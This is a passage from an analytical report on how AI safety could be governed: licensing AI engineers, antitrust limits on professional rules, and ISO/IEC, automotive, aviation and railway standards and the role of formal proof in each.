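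Under her plan, anyone who builds AI for commercial use would need a licence. Candidates would have to study at accredited universities, where courses on safety and ethics would be compulsory, and prove their competence. A board of practitioners and members of the public would set the requirements. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical guidelines for particular fields, such as medical AI. A tribunal could fine engineers who broke these rules, restrict their work or take away their licences, and people harmed by bad engineering could sue for malpractice. Researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence unless they offered products to the public.

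Sharma's best evidence that a minimum standard would help comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients or predicting how ill they would become. One review she cites examined 731 models and found only five prognostic tools that performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another examined 62 models that read chest images and found none fit for clinical use. Some developers had made basic errors in training or testing their tools, and hospitals were already using some of the tools. An ordinary exam could catch people who don't know how to test a model, even if it couldn't identify those who can make one safe.

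Sharma's plan would also remove several obstacles that stopped software licensing. The requirement would apply to people who work for companies, so the largest exemption would disappear. AI engineers could have their own examination and wouldn't have to learn thermodynamics. Sharma prefers a single federal licence, which would spare companies from having to deal with every state, although her earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma 2023), allows for state laws too.

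Sharma's plan does not settle who counts as an AI engineer. Knight and Leveson had asked whether a software licence should cover coders, testers, project managers or people who build spreadsheets. Sharma would let the board decide whether compiling training data or testing a model counts. This keeps the definition flexible, but Congress would have to vote for a licence without knowing how many people would need one.

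A simpler version would require only the person who approves the finished product to hold a licence. Sharma borrows this idea from the Hyatt case and wants whoever gives final approval to answer for everything from the choice of data to the testing. It would also suit companies where AI writes much of the code, because the engineer who signs for the AI's work would have a licence to lose. The signature would give little assurance, however, if one person had to approve more code than anyone could understand. A proof would help, because the engineer could concentrate on checking the specification and its assumptions.

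### No settled body of knowledge

A licensing examination needs agreed answers, but Knight and Leveson found no generally accepted body of knowledge for safety-critical software around 2000. An IEEE committee was trying to write down what every software engineer should know, but had explicitly left out the special skills that safety-critical systems require. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has argued for treating ordinary software developers as professionals, is sceptical about doing the same for AI engineers because their field is new and has little agreement on standards.

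Sharma replies that this is why the field should professionalise. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and accountants had to improvise rules for cryptocurrency. She notes that perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and that surgeons reused dropped instruments without sterilising them. Licensing laws, longer degrees and entrance examinations helped turn medicine into a respected profession. On this view, a profession can start with a crude minimum standard and raise it as knowledge improves.

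The medical comparison is only partly convincing because medicine was also gaining better knowledge at the time, including the new science of bacteriology, which its schools began to teach. Licensing can spread such knowledge and exclude people who ignore it, but it cannot produce the knowledge. If Congress had licensed surgeons before anyone understood infection, examiners could have tested their stitching without requiring them to sterilize their instruments, and patients would have kept dying of infections.

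For small controllers, an examiner could already ask a candidate to state the assumptions behind a design, find a gap in its specification and explain what a verifier's result covers. Knight and Leveson's objection to multiple-choice exams is weaker for questions like these. For example, a fair question could give one of the incomplete sorting specifications from the section on university courses and ask which of four programs meets it but fails to sort the list. The correct answer is beyond dispute, and candidates can't find it by memorising terms.

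For large language models, a licensed engineer could attest only that the company had followed certain procedures, or that the surrounding software limits what the model can access. The ACM council's worry about false assurance applies strongly here. If a newspaper reported that a licensed engineer had approved a chatbot, many readers would assume somebody had shown it to be safe. A licence limited to controllers with clear boundaries would cover far fewer products, but engineers would have good grounds for signing off on them.

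Malpractice law could even slow the adoption of proof. Sharma presents the customary standard as protecting careful engineers, because a jury cannot condemn them for doing what competent colleagues do. But if nearly all makers of pump controllers test their products and hardly any prove a dose limit, an engineer who only tests has met that standard. The profession would have to adopt proof through its guidelines or training before malpractice suits could push the remaining engineers to follow. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would gradually decide what good engineering is. An insurer might well offer lower premiums for proved controllers, but it might equally reward whatever paperwork looks best in court.

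### Whether engineers can refuse

Companies, not individuals, decide when to release software. Two professors at Rice University raised this objection to the Texas scheme in Communications of the ACM, noting that civil engineers, by contrast, often work alone or in small firms that serve clients directly. McNamara and colleagues note that engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software within the company but did not go to the authorities.

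Sharma thinks a licence would strengthen engineers' position with their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would be malpractice, and an AI company similarly couldn't order an engineer to skip a required safety check. The company would probably pay for the engineer's malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give it a reason to avoid putting its staff at risk. Engineers could also keep their licences if they left to start a rival firm.

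The hospital example works because the hospital cannot replace the doctor with someone who has no licence. An AI engineer would have the same power only if the law forbade the company to sell the product without a licensed engineer's signature. Otherwise the manager could ask somebody else to approve it. Even with such a law, a company could look for the most lenient licensed engineer. It would struggle to find one if most engineers who signed off dangerous products lost their licences, so the law's effect would depend heavily on enforcement.

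Medicine offers a discouraging precedent. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards are short of money and staff, and that the public often sees professional discipline as slow, secret and lenient. She recommends a well-funded federal board, public information about its cases, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). These remedies are sensible, but they make her plan depend on a competent government regulator, and she had hoped professional self-regulation would reduce the need for one.

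### Competition law

Engineers can also use professional rules to protect their incomes. Critics of licensing complain that it raises prices and keeps people out of work. Sharma concedes that some requirements are hard to defend, noting that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She argues that licensing makes more sense where customers cannot judge the quality of the work and mistakes can harm other people. AI fits that description, but established AI companies would benefit if an expensive licence kept new ones out.

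American competition law limits what members of a profession may agree to do. In the 1970s NSPE's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that a profession that considers competition dangerous has to ask Congress for an exception. The court left room for narrower rules, such as rules against deceptively low bids.

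An association of AI engineers could face the same difficulty if it forbade its members to work for any company that releases a model without a safety proof. Because this rule concerns product safety rather than price, a court might treat it more leniently. But the association could not win simply by arguing that competition between AI companies is dangerous, even if that is true. A rule against describing a system as proved safe when it has only been tested would be much easier to defend, since honest descriptions help buyers compare products. Competition law also constrains the bodies that write technical standards.

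Official licensing boards aren't automatically immune from antitrust law. In a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop people who weren't dentists from whitening teeth, the Supreme Court held that a board run by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Sharma suggests that at least half the members of an AI board should be people who do not practise AI engineering. This would reduce the profession's power to exclude competitors, but it would also leave the board with fewer members who could tell a sound specification from a bad one. The board could make up for that by taking expert advice in public.

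### IASEAI

AI safety researchers could now write professional rules through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, traces the association to the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In May 2024 Russell became chair of a steering committee to create a worldwide civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI. The association registered as a nonprofit in November 2024. It has a council, committees and working groups, and CDAC Network's director chairs a group on transparency and the "right to know".

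IASEAI resembles a campaign or a learned society more than a body that governs a profession. *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, from its partner Purdue University, describes a network of experts from universities, policy groups, civil society and industry. Humanitarian workers and philosophers bring useful knowledge to that work, but most of them would not be qualified to approve a controller.

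If the association adopted rules that bind its members, it could expel people who broke them, as AAAI can. Expulsion might matter to a researcher whose reputation depends on being trusted about safety, but it would matter much less to a company in a hurry, which would not have to employ any members. The people most willing to accept strict rules would also tend to be those who already behave well. The rules would need to be backed by law to have the force of a licence.

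The association could do more by helping to decide what the rules should contain. Russell's plan for adoption began with researchers agreeing on design templates, and licensing boards lack this kind of agreed material. IASEAI could turn the rules for small controllers suggested in the section on chip design into an agreed template. University lecturers could teach from it and examiners could set questions on it. Manufacturers would need a standards committee to make the same content precise enough to write into a contract.

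## How AI standards are written and what they say about proof

The committee most likely to do this for AI is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. SC 42 had published 39 standards by October 2025 and was working on 45 more, according to Standards Australia (2025). One of the published standards is about proving properties of neural networks, but companies can choose whether to prove anything.

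### From proposal to publication

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains that SC 42 responds to proposals from its members rather than setting its own agenda. In August 2024, SC 42 had 39 participating members, with one vote per country, and 26 observers. If enough members support a proposal and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. National bodies comment on it, the group revises it, and the countries then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO defines consensus as no important group keeping up serious opposition, so not everyone has to agree. The process usually takes about three years.

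The standard on proof is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Countries could vote on the draft from 12 July to 4 October 2022, and ISO/IEC published the standard in August 2023, so the last part of the process alone took over a year.

Committees can also publish documents that need less agreement. A technical report only gives information. A technical specification or a publicly available specification (PAS) can contain requirements, and committees often use one when a field is still changing too fast for a full standard.

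ISO and IEC don't pay the experts. Employers usually cover their time and travel, and some national bodies charge for taking part. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety*, a post to a specialist mailing list, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2024) gave DIN's fees as one reason for not taking part and said he would rather be paid for his expertise. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft helped pay for the October 2025 meeting in Australia. Sponsoring a meeting doesn't give a company a vote, but large companies can afford to send staff to meetings for years, which university researchers who work on verification often can't.

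Readers also have to pay for the standards, because ISO and IEC are funded partly by sales. ISO/IEC 24029-2, which is 23 pages long, costs 135 Swiss francs. Mead and Conway's chip design rules spread partly because lecturers could hand out draft chapters, but nobody can lawfully hand out copies of this standard.

### Standards for companies and standards for products

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a process standard published in December 2023. A company that follows it must adopt a policy on AI, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received its certificate in January 2025.

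The infusion pump manufacturer could meet all of this without proving that its pump never exceeds a dose limit. If its staff followed the company's risk assessment procedure and gave reasons for concluding that testing was enough, the auditor would have no grounds to object.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, make the same point about ISO 27001, an older standard on information security. They argue that ISO 27001 governs how a company manages security, whereas AI also needs standards for how a finished model behaves. They propose a machine-readable label for each AI product that would show its bias, energy use and data sources. The proposed label doesn't include proofs, but it could easily list proved properties written in the specification language VNN-LIB.

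Process standards are still useful. They apply to systems of any size, including those nobody can prove anything about, and a company that has to write down its assumptions may notice a bad one. They are also much easier to agree on, since a committee can require a risk assessment without knowing how to make the risk small.

### Formal methods for neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals with robustness, a neural network's ability to keep performing as its inputs vary. According to the standard's introduction, statistics can demonstrate robustness, "but proving it requires some form of formal analysis". An engineer whose employer wants to advertise a product as proved robust when it has only been tested could cite this sentence alongside the ACM code's rule on honesty.

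The committee defined four kinds of property, including stability, sensitivity and relevance. Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes. For example, a network still labels a photograph "car" after someone rotates it by up to five degrees. Sensitivity concerns how much a numerical output, such as a dose, changes when the input does. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most. A network that recognises vehicles should rely on features such as the wheels, not on the background.

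Reachability applies to a system that acts repeatedly, such as one that steers an aircraft away from others. It concerns whether the system can ever get into a bad state, such as a collision. To check this, the company needs a model of how each action changes the environment, which is effectively a world model even if it isn't called one. The water tank proof in the section on readiness was a reachability proof.

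A proof would settle much more for some of these properties than for others. The committee conceded that experts may disagree about whether a relevance result is acceptable, and suggested that they could resolve the disagreement by voting. By contrast, a reachability proof can show that a whole system avoids an accident, provided the model of the environment is correct.

In ISO's drafting language, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Most of the requirements attached to the four properties concern how a company states its claim. Suppose the pump manufacturer wants to show that the dose never exceeds 1.4. It shall carry out the analysis over a defined domain, the set of inputs the claim covers, and describe that domain by clearly defined attributes, such as "scaled blood readings from 0.4 to 0.6". It shall also state the threshold, which here is 1.4.

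The standard doesn't set the threshold. If 1.4 is already an overdose, the manufacturer can comply and still harm patients. It also doesn't require the range to include the reading of 0.8 that a very sick patient might produce. That the domain "should" be sufficient for the network's task is only a recommendation, so leaving such patients out wouldn't breach a requirement.

A check can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results are common even when a property is true, as happened when interval bounds were too loose to prove that the dose stays below 1.2. Proof is optional under 24029-2, which offers a method to companies that want one and treats formal methods as a complement to testing. The standard is useful because it makes claims comparable. A hospital can use it to compare two suppliers' claims that their networks are robust only if both suppliers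 checked the same task, over the same domain and for the same objective.

Many claims that meet these rules will be narrow. The committee noted that companies more often verify local properties, which hold around one example, because these are easier to specify. Proving that a network gives one photograph the same label when it is rotated does not prove that it will do so for another photograph. A global property covers every valid input, so someone has to define which inputs are valid. This is feasible for a collision-avoidance network, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, but much harder for images, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself.

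The committee was optimistic about how well formal methods scale. It acknowledged that the methods can have trouble with large neural networks, then called them applicable to all types of neural network. That claim is true, since researchers have verified small examples of each type, but it could mislead a manager who has a large network.

### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electronic or software controls working correctly, as when a press has to stop if someone reaches into it. The parent standard is IEC 61508, and industries such as car making have derived their own versions. When SC 42 reviewed the field, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade its use.

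The review became ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. India adopted it unchanged that June as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It classifies each use of AI by how much safety depends on it. Imagine an infusion pump with a separate safety system that stops it when the dose becomes dangerous. The six usage levels might then look like this:

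| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A network decides when to stop the pump |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but can't make its decisions | A network looks for faults in the safety system's sensor |
| B1 | Helps to develop the safety system and can make decisions about it | An AI writes the code that stops the pump |
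| B2 | Helps to develop the safety system without making such decisions | An AI suggests tests to the engineers |
| C | Is outside the safety system but can affect it indirectly | A network sets the normal dose, so its mistakes determine how often the pump has to stop |
| D | Is outside the safety system and can't affect it | A network drafts notes for nurses in a sealed-off part of the computer |

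The other half of the scheme sorts the technology into three classes. AI is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it entirely under existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards cover part of the work and additional methods can cover the rest. It is in Class III if nobody knows which methods would reduce the risk enough. One product may contain parts from several classes. The software libraries that run a network can be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

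A small controller with a proved output limit looks like a good candidate for Class II, with the proof as one of the additional methods. For Class III technology, the committee knew of no suitable set of requirements at any level from A1 to C, so it could be used only at level D. The committee gave a sandbox as an example of the separation that level D requires. This makes the verified software described earlier more useful, because engineers who can prove that an AI cannot get out of its sandbox have much better evidence for putting it at level D, even if they understand little about the AI itself.

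*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design that uses level D differently. Its AI predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand their situation. An independent emergency shutdown system, built from conventional electronics, provides the protection, so the designers can use the AI without proving anything about it. The separation is incomplete, because operators who trust a wrong prediction may walk into the gas before the shutdown takes effect.

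TR 5469 discusses formal proof in an annex that considers whether each technique in IEC 61508 works for AI. It concludes that some formal proof is possible but "hardly possible for the whole AI application", because the executable code is too large. The annex also notes that requirements can be hard to specify. For example, a car must detect every pedestrian, but nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian that covers cases such as a person in a wheelchair.

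Under IEC 61508, engineers should reduce risk first by making the design itself safe, then by adding guards and protective devices, and finally by giving users information. TR 5469 covers only guards and protective devices. It offers no method for making the design itself safe, which is the main focus of researchers who want AI that is safe by design.

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. Its successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification and will contain requirements. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, the proposal that began TS 22440, says the specification is needed because existing standards don't fully address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. The aim is to permit more AI in such systems as well as to control it.

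According to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine run by AI, and for AI that helps design or verify safety functions. The last category could eventually cover a model that writes proofs.

The proposal for ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was circulated in about August 2023, and SC 42 registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. The vote and comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. The hydrogen paper still cited TS 22440 as a committee draft in October 2026, more than three years after the proposal. Until the text is final, a manufacturer can't rely on anything in it about proof.

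### Cars and aircraft

Car makers can already use ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 and which covers AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it fits with two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with accidents in which nothing has broken but a camera or an algorithm wasn't good enough for the situation.

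Engineers following ISO 26262 start with the safety requirements for the vehicle function and divide them among its parts. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this division to the AI. The paper's example is a network that estimates how much charge remains in a battery. If overcharging could start a fire, the engineers might limit the error allowed in the estimate. When the network can't meet that limit, they have to change the design around the network, perhaps by adding a conventional cut-off.

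Verifiers fit naturally here, because an engineer who has set a numerical limit for a network has written most of a specification. But ISO/PAS 8800 requires only a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the AI is safe enough. The evidence can come from tests, simulation, analysis or proof, so proof is optional. Car makers who want to use it can turn to 24029-2, which covers formal methods. That standard is one of more than twenty on AI and software listed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), and a company can build a respectable argument from the others.

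Aircraft makers are waiting for a joint standard from SAE International, a US engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics. The two began working together on machine learning in 2019 and published a statement of concerns about applying existing rules to machine learning in 2021. Under aircraft software rules from before AI, engineers are expected to trace code back to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do that for a single parameter in a trained network.

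The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for AI in aviation (ARP6983/ED-324) was still a draft in 2025. It concentrates on models whose training ends before they enter service, which excludes networks that keep learning in flight. It describes a development process, so proof would be one source of evidence but not required for approval. Aviation is still one of the most likely fields for proof to become normal. The collision-avoidance networks that researchers have verified for years are small, their inputs have clear physical meanings, and aircraft makers already expect to justify their software to a regulator.

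### Large language models

None of these standards contains a requirement that anyone could use to prove that a large language model will behave safely. The first problem is defining the domain, the set of inputs that a proof would cover. As an example of how to describe a domain of texts, 24029-2 suggests giving the maximum sentence length. This makes the set of inputs finite, which a verifier needs, but it doesn't distinguish a request for a poison recipe from a request for a cake recipe.

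The four properties don't help much either. A stability proof could show that a model gives the same answer to several wordings of a question, even if that answer is harmful. The standard does cover transformers, the type of network used in language models. The committee said that their self-attention layers, which relate each word to the others, were the hardest part to verify, and described a method that breaks each layer into simpler operations. It didn't suggest that anyone had applied this method to a commercial chatbot.

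Functional safety standards do not cover most of what chatbots do. They apply to equipment under control, such as a press or a car, and to the electronics that keep it safe. They would cover a language model that operates a robot but not one that persuades a teenager to stop eating, even though TR 5469 counts damage to health as harm.

Researchers have begun to propose safety measurements for AI agents. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it asks for confirmation before risky steps, and whether people can interrupt it. Engineers could use the results as evidence in a functional safety analysis, but these tests would not prove that the agent is safe.

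No international standard requires a company that makes language models to do more than hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and publish its test results. A product standard could go further today by requiring proofs about the software around the model, such as an agent's sandbox.

### Drafts from AI safety institutes

Fort hopes governments can make up for what standards committees lack. Several countries have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies whose technical staff study and test advanced AI. Fort proposes three ways the institutes could help write standards, and rates each for speed, legitimacy and expertise.

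In one, institutes and similar bodies from the signatories of the Seoul Declaration would write standards together. The European Union and ten countries, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed the declaration at an AI summit in May 2024. Fort rates this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, since most of its members are rich and allied with one another. The group could agree on safety thresholds for advanced models and then submit them to SC 42 as drafts.

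Another version would include China. It might produce less ambitious standards, such as plans for responding to accidents, but both of the leading AI powers would have accepted them. Alternatively, the institutes could work through SC 42 as it is. Each country's standards body already holds its only seat, so an institute would have to advise that body or get one of its own experts nominated. Fort considers this the easiest option to arrange and the most legitimate, but rates it low on speed and expertise.

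Submitting drafts from the smaller group to SC 42 looks like the best of these arrangements. Specialists would do the technical work before the committee started, and countries outside the group would still get a vote. Most institutes would have to take on a task that governments didn't give them, and they would need more staff to do it. The American institute already had standards in its remit when Fort wrote, but the British one, which Fort considered the leader in the field, did not.

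More expertise might not produce standards about proof, because the institutes' technical work is mainly testing models and their drafts would probably standardise tests. Such standards would be worthwhile, since developers currently run different tests and report them differently, but they would not advance the use of proof. An institute that wanted to promote proof could draft a product standard for sandboxes or small controllers, with help from the organisers of the verification competition.

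Cooperation with China has become somewhat easier to imagine. In 2024 China had no official equivalent of the institutes. In November 2026 the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, with researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge, led the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which a member of BSI also contributed. It assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from advanced AI. Most did better on institutions than on technical evaluation or verifying that rules are followed. The report calls for evaluations that other countries can compare and review. It uses "verification" to mean checking that companies keep their safety commitments, so agreement on verification would not amount to agreement on mathematical proof.

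The standards bodies ISO and IEC issued the Seoul Statement with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, on 2 December 2025, at a summit in Seoul for more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) reports that the three organizations promised to take account of the social side of technology, deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights, involve a wider range of people, and help more countries and companies develop skills in AI.

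These commitments are reasonable for organisations that big companies could otherwise dominate, but they do little for provable safety because none of them covers how to establish that a system is safe. Training more people could eventually help if some of them learn to write specifications.

### Expertise and consensus

Ladkin complains that many of the people writing these standards don't know enough about AI. Of those he knew who were working on AI and functional safety, one or perhaps two had any experience of AI before the work began. He wrote that many colleagues could not distinguish the small networks that help to fly aircraft from the large models behind ChatGPT. He also thought that the picture of an AI system in TR 5469 didn't match how engineers build AI into control systems. He was describing people he knew, not the whole committee, but Fort reaches a similar view of SC 42, whose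 members are general standards bodies that depend on advice from their national industries.

The published text of ISO/IEC 24029-2 contains two errors that were not in the 2022 draft. The draft correctly defined a model as a "formal expression of a theory", but the published version gives that definition for "model checking", a technique for examining every state a system can reach. The draft also explained that a sensitive network responds when a change in its input is informative. The published note describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output in that case, which contradicts the definition directly above it. Both errors got through the final checks, even though the document is about mathematical precision. Neither affects the method, and a specialist would see what the committee meant.

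Another common objection is that the search for consensus waters standards down, which can happen but doesn't happen to every clause. If most companies can't meet a requirement, they will ask their national bodies to oppose it, and a committee can often end the opposition by replacing "shall" with "should". But at least one clause in 24029-2 became stricter between the draft and the published standard. The draft said that a domain "needs to be determined" by clearly defined attributes if it is to be of practical use, and the published standard changed this to "shall be". Every verifier needs such a domain anyway, so the change doesn't show that a committee would impose a requirement that companies would find hard to meet.

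Wasi and colleagues worry that established companies can make a standard too demanding, either by filling it with requirements that small rivals can't afford or by tying it to their own tools. A rule that required proofs from one company's verifier would do the latter. Writing specifications in an open language such as VNN-LIB, and letting any tool produce the proof, would largely avoid the problem.

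Defenders of consensus usually argue that people use the resulting standards. India could adopt TR 5469 unchanged five months after it appeared, partly because every participating country had been able to comment on it. A stricter text written by a few experts might have gone unused. Weak standards can also be improved. Committees typically review their standards every five years and can do so sooner, so 24029-2 would come up for review by 2028. A new edition could require companies to state their properties in VNN-LIB and to publish any proofs they have in a form that an independent program can check. Neither change would force companies to prove anything, but buyers could see which suppliers had proved their systems' properties.

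### Whether trained systems can be checked against rules

In *When code isn't law* (2025, first published online in June 2024), Judge, Nitzberg and Russell raise a deeper problem than slow or inexpert committees. Regulators of older technologies could check a design against the rules. For example, an inspector can use a boiler's drawings to check the thickness of its walls. The behaviour of a deep learning system emerges from training and not from anyone's intentions, so Judge and colleagues argue that people can't directly analyse or specify such a system, or audit it against regulations. If they are right, a product standard for trained AI would have no analysable design to refer to.

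SC 42 had made a similar observation in TR 5469. The committee wrote that machine learning developers start more from data than from a specification, and it listed the lack of a prior specification first among the obstacles to checking such systems. Class III is in effect a category for AI to which the argument fully applies.

It applies less well to small networks. Verifiers in the 2026 competition analysed trained networks directly and settled most of the problems, each of which came with a specification written in advance. A verifier needs only the values of a network's parameters and a property to check, regardless of how the parameters were produced. The obstacles are size and the lack of a specification. Training often leads to these obstacles but not always, and a controller with one input and a dose limit has neither.

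Judge and colleagues still see a role for regulators. *When Code Isn't Law* (2024), a summary by Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists what they think regulation will probably need, including licences, disclosure of training data, powers to intervene quickly and formal verification of how systems behave. They want policymakers to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into provably safe architectures. Regulators can require formal verification only for systems that can be verified, so this combination would push companies towards verifiable designs.

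A more modest option, which doesn't depend on new architectures, is for a standards committee to set separate requirements for the trained part of a product and the part that people or coding agents wrote to a specification. For the trained part, it can require proofs where the network is small, and tests and containment where it is large. Judge and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to the written part, which includes the sandbox and the shutdown system, so committees could already require proof that this part meets its specification.

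## Older standards that called for proof of software and chips

Committees and governments have included proof in standards for ordinary software since the 1980s. Aviation and railway standards allowed manufacturers to use proof but did not require it. The American and British defence departments required it for their most critical systems. Chip makers began using proof in the 1990s, though no standard required it.

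### Aircraft software

An airliner cannot carry passengers until an aviation authority accepts evidence that its software is safe. Manufacturers normally produce that evidence by following DO-178, which the American organisation RTCA publishes with EUROCAE. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, relied heavily on testing. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development. The safety record was very good, since nobody had traced a death to software that failed to implement its requirements.

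That record leaves out deaths caused by wrong requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software did what its designers had specified and repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

Airbus began moving formal tools from its researchers to its development teams in 2001. Since 2002 it has used "unit proof" in place of some unit tests, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. In a unit test, an engineer runs one small function on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. In a unit proof, the engineer writes in logic what the function must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it for every input.

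Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, give an example from a real Airbus component. The function reads two bits in a hardware register to report whether a data transfer has finished. If the "busy" bit is set, it must return "busy". If that bit is clear and the "error" bit is set, it must return "error", and if both are clear it must return "OK". The specification therefore gives one answer for each of the four possible combinations of bits. It also requires the function to read the register exactly once. The tool proved without human help that the code follows these rules.

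DO-178B treated testing as the normal method, so Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative. The next edition, DO-178C, came out in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that lets manufacturers replace some tests with proof. Airbus had already been doing this for nine years. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, DO-333 documents Airbus's work on the A380 as an example.

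The committee also had to replace a safeguard that only makes sense for tests. Testers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that never ran may hide a fault or serve no purpose. A proof doesn't run the code at all. A manufacturer that uses proof must instead show that:

- it has proved every requirement in full and justified every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can produce;
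- the requirements specify an output for every input condition;
- no output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on;
- the program contains no code that serves no requirement, which people have to check by review.

These checks catch many gaps in a specification, but Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. Under the first check, the infusion pump's maker would have to justify its range of readings from 0.4 to 0.6. ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't require that justification.

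Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun a proof automatically when they change the code. Dassault, which makes business jets, tried proof on flight-control software. An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis, about as long as engineers had previously spent checking the same properties by hand for every release. Proof therefore saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one, provided no major redesign forced the expert to start again.

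Moy worked for a company that sells verification tools and Ledinot for Dassault, so neither was neutral. Brahmi and colleagues, all writing from inside the Airbus programme, are more restrained. When they wrote in 2018, verification still accounted for about 70 per cent of development costs. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent, but Brahmi and colleagues expected a cut of 50 per cent. About 90 per cent of the code in their new projects was suitable for unit proof, and the tool completed about 90 per cent of those proofs automatically once engineers had supplied the loop invariants. But they thought fully formal development was still impractical for most aircraft software. After 16 years, proof had taken over one stage of the work, and engineers still tested how the parts worked together.

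Formal methods also made some Airbus software faster. Aircraft engineers often avoid compiler settings that speed up a program, because the compiler may rearrange the code so much that engineers can no longer check the output against the source. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code does, so engineers can use such settings safely. Bernardi and colleagues report that it improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12 per cent.

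### Railway software and Paris line 14

European railway suppliers long followed the software standard EN 50128. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, published the successor, EN 50716, as *Railway Applications* (2023). In Slovakia, EN 50128 remained valid until 30 October 2026, according to ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024).

CENELEC sorts safety software into four integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding, and says how strongly it recommends each technique at each level. Formal proof of a software component is "recommended" at levels 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at levels 3 and 4. A company that omits a highly recommended technique normally has to explain what it did instead.

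In practice this puts little pressure on anyone. CENELEC also lists approved combinations of techniques, which an assessor must accept if the company has applied them correctly. At levels 3 and 4, one combination is proof, testing and a measure of how much code the tests covered. Another replaces proof with static analysis, in which engineers or tools examine the code without running it. A company can therefore skip proof and still be sure of the assessor's approval. A company that proves its code must still test it, whereas under DO-333 an aircraft manufacturer could drop some tests.

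CENELEC's advice on AI is much more discouraging, listing AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four levels. A company that wants a neural network in a safety function therefore has to justify the choice. A draft amendment would add guidance but keep this rating, according to *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from EVS, Estonia's standards body. The drafters explain that standards for checking AI in safety-critical railway systems are still immature. They also want to clarify that the restriction is meant for safety functions and does not strictly apply to the tools engineers use to build them.

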